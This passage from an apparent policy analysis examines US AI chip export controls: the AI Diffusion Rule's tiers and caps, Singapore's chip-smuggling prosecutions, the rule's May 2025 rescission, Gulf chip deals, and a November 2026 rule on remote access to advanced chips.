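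| United Arab Emirates | about 0.4 gigawatts | G42's near-term plans; its long-term Middle East pipeline was 5 gigawatts |

Harithas expected some of this investment to move to tier one, above all to Australia, which had about 3 gigawatts planned.

Malaysia stood to lose the most. Nearly half of its 2027 capacity was suited to the newest Nvidia chips. At the density of Microsoft's sites in the United Arab Emirates, that share could hold roughly 900,000 H100s, about 18 times the country's cap. Approved companies could have filled part of the gap, but Harithas thought the 7 percent limit would probably constrain Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment.

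But part of Malaysia's loss was arguably a success for the rule. Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, or about 18 percent of the total. American officials already worried about this kind of remote use of chips, so they would hardly have seen ByteDance's departure as a loss.

Harithas wanted to keep the rule but amend it. He proposed a "Tier 2A" for countries that had large data center investments and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get higher caps and faster approvals. He also accepted that if human-level AI was only two or three years away, Washington might reasonably decide that alienating tier-two countries was worth it.

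### Singapore

Allen's account implies that a country in Singapore's position would crack down on smuggling to earn better treatment. Harithas would expect it to cooperate in public and quietly reduce its dependence on Washington.

The gap between Nvidia's billing and shipping figures for Singapore is little evidence for or against either account. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The rest of the sales billed there involved no shipments into the country. Allen's figure of 2 percent may measure something slightly different, but it also suggests that Singapore serves as a billing center.

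The criminal case concerns servers that did enter Singapore. On 26 February 2025 the authorities raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud (Fortune, 2025). The transactions were worth $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Investigators found that servers had gone on to Malaysia. The suspects bought from server makers and not directly from Nvidia, so these servers probably have little to do with the billing gap.

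In his March 2025 report for CSIS, Allen suggested that Singapore's tougher line "may reflect its concerns about being relegated to tier 2 status". The timing fits, since the raids came six weeks after the rule. But Singapore was already in tier two, so it could only have been hoping to leave it. It was also under other pressure. DeepSeek's success had drawn attention to smuggled chips, and American lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a January letter calling for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down.

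Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, gave a different explanation. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, that no foreign government had supplied it and that the United States had made no request. He didn't mention the tiers. A minister would be unlikely to admit to acting out of fear of Washington, so his account doesn't rule out Allen's. But fear of tier two cannot explain why prosecutors kept going after BIS announced that it would drop the rule. By November 2026, eighteen months after that announcement, they had charged five people and six companies.

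Singapore also showed no sign of the drift that Harithas predicted. Shanmugam said he expected companies there to take other countries' export controls into account, and he offered to support any American investigation. But Harithas expected cooperation in public and hedging in private, so a few months of public cooperation cannot refute the prediction.

### How much weight Allen gave the costs

On the podcast, Allen gave almost no weight to the diplomatic harm the tiers might do. When Schwartz asked how partners outside tier one would react, he listed benefits and no drawbacks. He spoke the day the rule came out, before most governments had responded. By March they had, and Allen warned in his CSIS report that enforcement would suffer if the Trump administration drove allied countries to stop cooperating. Yet he said only that tier two may have prompted Singapore's crackdown, and did not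 consider whether it might also drive allies away.

Allen's clearest warning is in the paper on the Emirates. He and his colleagues wrote that rigidly confining American AI to the United States and its allies would do little to win influence in "swing states" that did not want to choose between Washington and Beijing. The AI Diffusion Rule was less rigid than that, and they thought it would strengthen Microsoft's position abroad. Still, Allen plainly knew that these states could take American chips and keep hedging between the two powers.

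Allen was more favorable to the tiers than the evidence justified, mainly because he generalized from the Emirates. The Emirates already needed licenses, had spent months negotiating and had a national company with a good chance of approval, so the rule offered them more than it offered most countries. He said little about countries that would lose existing access.

His belief that transformative AI was only a few years away partly explains this, since a few years of resentment would then be a small drawback. But stopping smugglers in those years would have required help from the same governments. Shanmugam told reporters that no country could police an international chain of sales alone, and he was waiting for information from Malaysia, another tier-two country.

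## The May 2025 rescission and what replaced the rule

Allen thought Trump's officials might want to keep the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025 he told CSIS listeners that it was tough on China and created a strong incentive to build in America, a combination the new administration could find "really appealing". Trump's team had said it wanted upcoming data centers built in the United States, and the rule's 50 percent limit favored building there.

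Allen also looked at who was joining the government. Marco Rubio, the incoming secretary of state, had responded as a senator to each of Biden's chip-control packages by pointing out loopholes and asking for tougher controls. Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, was a China hawk. Trump's officials could hardly object to a big export control issued between an election and an inauguration, because the first Trump administration had restricted exports to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. Allen expected Senator Cruz to lead the opposition and lobby the administration.

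Allen gave little weight to the administration's interest in selling American technology abroad, though he never predicted outright that Trump would keep the rule. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, Trump's team felt strongly that controls like these hurt American companies overseas by capping their revenue and market share. Allen's argument about scarce chips addresses the complaint about revenue but not the one about market share.

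### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply, BIS announced it was dropping the rule. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), BIS said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, as Nvidia had complained. It also said they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", which was close to Harithas's warning and Poland's complaint. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told his enforcement officials to ignore the rule.

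BIS promised one regulation to formalize the rescission and another to replace the rule, but gave no date for either. *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, therefore describes the announcement as a statement of intent. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, and exporters were relying on Kessler's instruction.

The older controls also remained. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, noted that exporters would still need licenses for more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Dropping the rule therefore did not open the Gulf to unlimited sales. Poland no longer faced the prospect of a cap.

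BIS issued three guidance documents the same day:

- The first warned companies about using Chinese AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend series in particular. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) identifies its legal basis as General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods that a person knows are connected to an export violation. CSET summarized the message as a warning that using these chips probably breaks American law.
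- The second concerned American chips that train or run Chinese AI models. BIS reminded companies that its existing "catch-all" controls could apply even to goods and services that would not otherwise need a license.
- The third advised companies on how to keep smugglers out of their supply chains.

The Huawei warning supported Allen's premise that countries had no Chinese alternative, because BIS was now warning Huawei's potential customers that they might face legal trouble as well as a shortage. The document on Chinese models covered remote access, the use of chips over the internet from another country. But it was a warning about existing law, and Chinese companies could keep renting American chips abroad for another eighteen months.

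### Chips for the Gulf

Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and American companies were announcing deals there. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a new Saudi AI company, for a 500-megawatt data center, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). The Emirati deal was much bigger. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, it covered up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth reportedly for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in a planned 5-gigawatt cluster.

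The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the Emirates at 50,000 H100 equivalents over three years. If the chips were Nvidia's B200s, each worth about 2.3 H100s, the country would instead receive about 1.1 million H100 equivalents a year.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because approved companies could have bought chips outside the cap. G42's share would be about 230,000 H100 equivalents a year. Over three years that is 680,000, roughly twice what an approved Emirati company could have held in 2027. The American companies' share would be about 900,000 a year. They would have needed about 13 million H100 equivalents between them worldwide to put one year's supply in the Emirates without breaking the 7 percent limit.

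The deal followed the pattern Allen had admired in G42's agreement with Microsoft, since American companies would run most of the computing power and a trusted local partner would get some of its own. But Washington negotiated the terms with one government at a time, whereas under the AI Diffusion Rule it would have published them for everyone. A Commerce Department official told Axios that any such deal needed the department's approval.

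Members of both parties worried about leaks to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, reported that the agreements had progressed more slowly than expected while Gulf governments waited for export licenses. The US government eventually let Humain and G42 buy up to 35,000 chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That was far fewer than 500,000 a year, but the approval reversed an earlier American refusal to sell directly to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf.

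Allen had praised the rule for giving countries clarity. The Gulf governments got a promise of far more chips but had to wait for individual approvals, which Emirati officials had complained about before the rule existed.

### Allen after the rescission

Allen discussed the decision the next day on the AI Policy Podcast, in the episode *The AI Diffusion Rule is Rescinded, AI Executives Testify Before Congress* (2025). The segment was the episode's longest, at more than 18 minutes. The published description lists the topic but does not indicate whether Allen approved.

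In his reports and testimony, Allen defended controls on China both before and after the rescission. He could therefore accept the end of the caps on friendly countries and still want strict controls on China.

The biggest dispute over those controls soon concerned the H200, an Nvidia chip similar to the H100 but with more and faster memory. The administration decided to allow some H200 sales to China. In *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*, on 22 January 2026, Allen evaluated BIS's new export policy for the chip and discussed Beijing's decision to block imports of it. He covered the subject again in an episode on 24 March, after Nvidia had received permission to sell H200s to China. That episode also covered the indictment of a cofounder of the server maker Super Micro for smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

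The descriptions of these episodes don't give a verdict on the sales either, but two of Allen's earlier arguments count against the sales. He argued that chips sold to China come out of other customers' allocations. He also argued that Chinese companies would buy whatever Huawei made, in which case H200s would add to China's computing power and not merely replace Huawei's chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly concludes that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and help it build better models.

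Supporters of the sales hope to keep China dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that dependence will give Washington leverage. Beijing's decision to block the H200 is evidence against the bet, since it suggests that Chinese leaders saw the danger of dependence and were willing to give up chips to avoid it.

### How the new rule came about

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of it through a new interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Although BIS issued the new rule, it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's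 official term for AI.) Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term and describes the way it came about as a "Commerce coup" by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Earlier that month, a smuggling scandal had broken over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Press reports said the Commerce Department had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) writes that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and then obtained billions of dollars in financing to buy AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because the company was Singaporean on paper.

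Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that, in total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the ratio of chips to power at Microsoft's sites in the Emirates, that is at least 750,000 H100s, not far from Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025.

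The AI Diffusion Rule would have made Megaspeed's purchases harder from May 2025 onward. Suppliers would have needed a license to sell the company more than about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year, and Singapore's cap would have limited the total. In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but the company continued to get chips from other Nvidia customers, who would also have needed licenses for those sales. The rule would not have affected chips that Megaspeed already had.

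### What the new rule requires

The most important new requirement concerns remote access. BIS had advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore use the same chip in a Malaysian data center.

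BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if the exporter knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 760 H100 equivalents, far fewer than the thousands that developers use to train the largest models.

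A data center owner can also need a license after the chips arrive, if it starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers. Owners that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next.

McGuire says the rule prohibits China from renting large quantities of chips, but it is somewhat milder than that, because BIS will consider applications case by case. The threshold is also worded to apply to a single data center or to several that operate as one, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on such scattered chips, but it could use them to run models it had already trained.

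The second new requirement is a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This puts a French cloud company that wants to build in Malaysia at a disadvantage against Microsoft. It would not have had that disadvantage under Biden's rule, which offered universal status to both.

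BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and BIS left fewer ways to overcome that presumption. McGuire says this restores a Biden-era restriction that officials had not fully enforced. It addresses orders placed through shell companies, like those Huawei had placed with TSMC.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
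|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a license | Every country, with exceptions | The countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| National caps | About 50,000 H100 equivalents per tier-two country, 2025 to 2027 | None |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Tier-one buyers promised not to rent chips to outsiders for training the most powerful models | License above about 760 H100 equivalents |
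| American companies building abroad | Approval, security standards and limits on location for projects beyond a country's cap | No license in the five added countries if the exporter reports the sale |
| Model weights | License for the most powerful closed models | No such control |

BIS kept two pieces of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS regulate chips made abroad with American technology. BIS now uses this worldwide jurisdiction for fewer countries.

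The new rule does not affect most of the friendly countries that had objected to tier two, but it does affect Malaysia and Singapore. Washington is offering those two much less than Allen's "diplomatic carrot". BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The warning may bring quicker cooperation, but it could also cause resentment among governments whose help BIS needs.

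### Early effects and remaining gaps

Companies reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects. Some of this may be temporary, since companies often stop shipments while their lawyers study a new rule.

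Morrison Foerster also warns of a dispute over whether earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely were legal. The firm calls BIS's assertions on this point in the new rule "significant but contestable." Operators could reply that BIS had twice advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

The day before the rule took effect, Kurland (2026) examined its consequences for industry and for competition with China in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, written at CSIS. Allen had left CSIS seven months earlier.

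Chinese companies can still use American chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data center there and use it from abroad. Suppliers also don't need a license to sell chips to Chinese-owned firms in the United States. One of these firms is Aivres, an affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. McGuire says Aivres had been a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

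Rhodium Group estimated that if Washington enforced the controls on smuggling and remote access and also withdrew the H200 licenses, the American lead over China in computing power in 2027 would double from six times to twelve. By 2030 the lead could be from five to seventeen times, depending on how many chips China manages to make. If Trump instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies, the lead would shrink to between three and five times by 2030. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

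Congress may limit Trump's choices. McGuire expects it to pass three export control measures by the end of 2026. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, out of China for at least 18 months.
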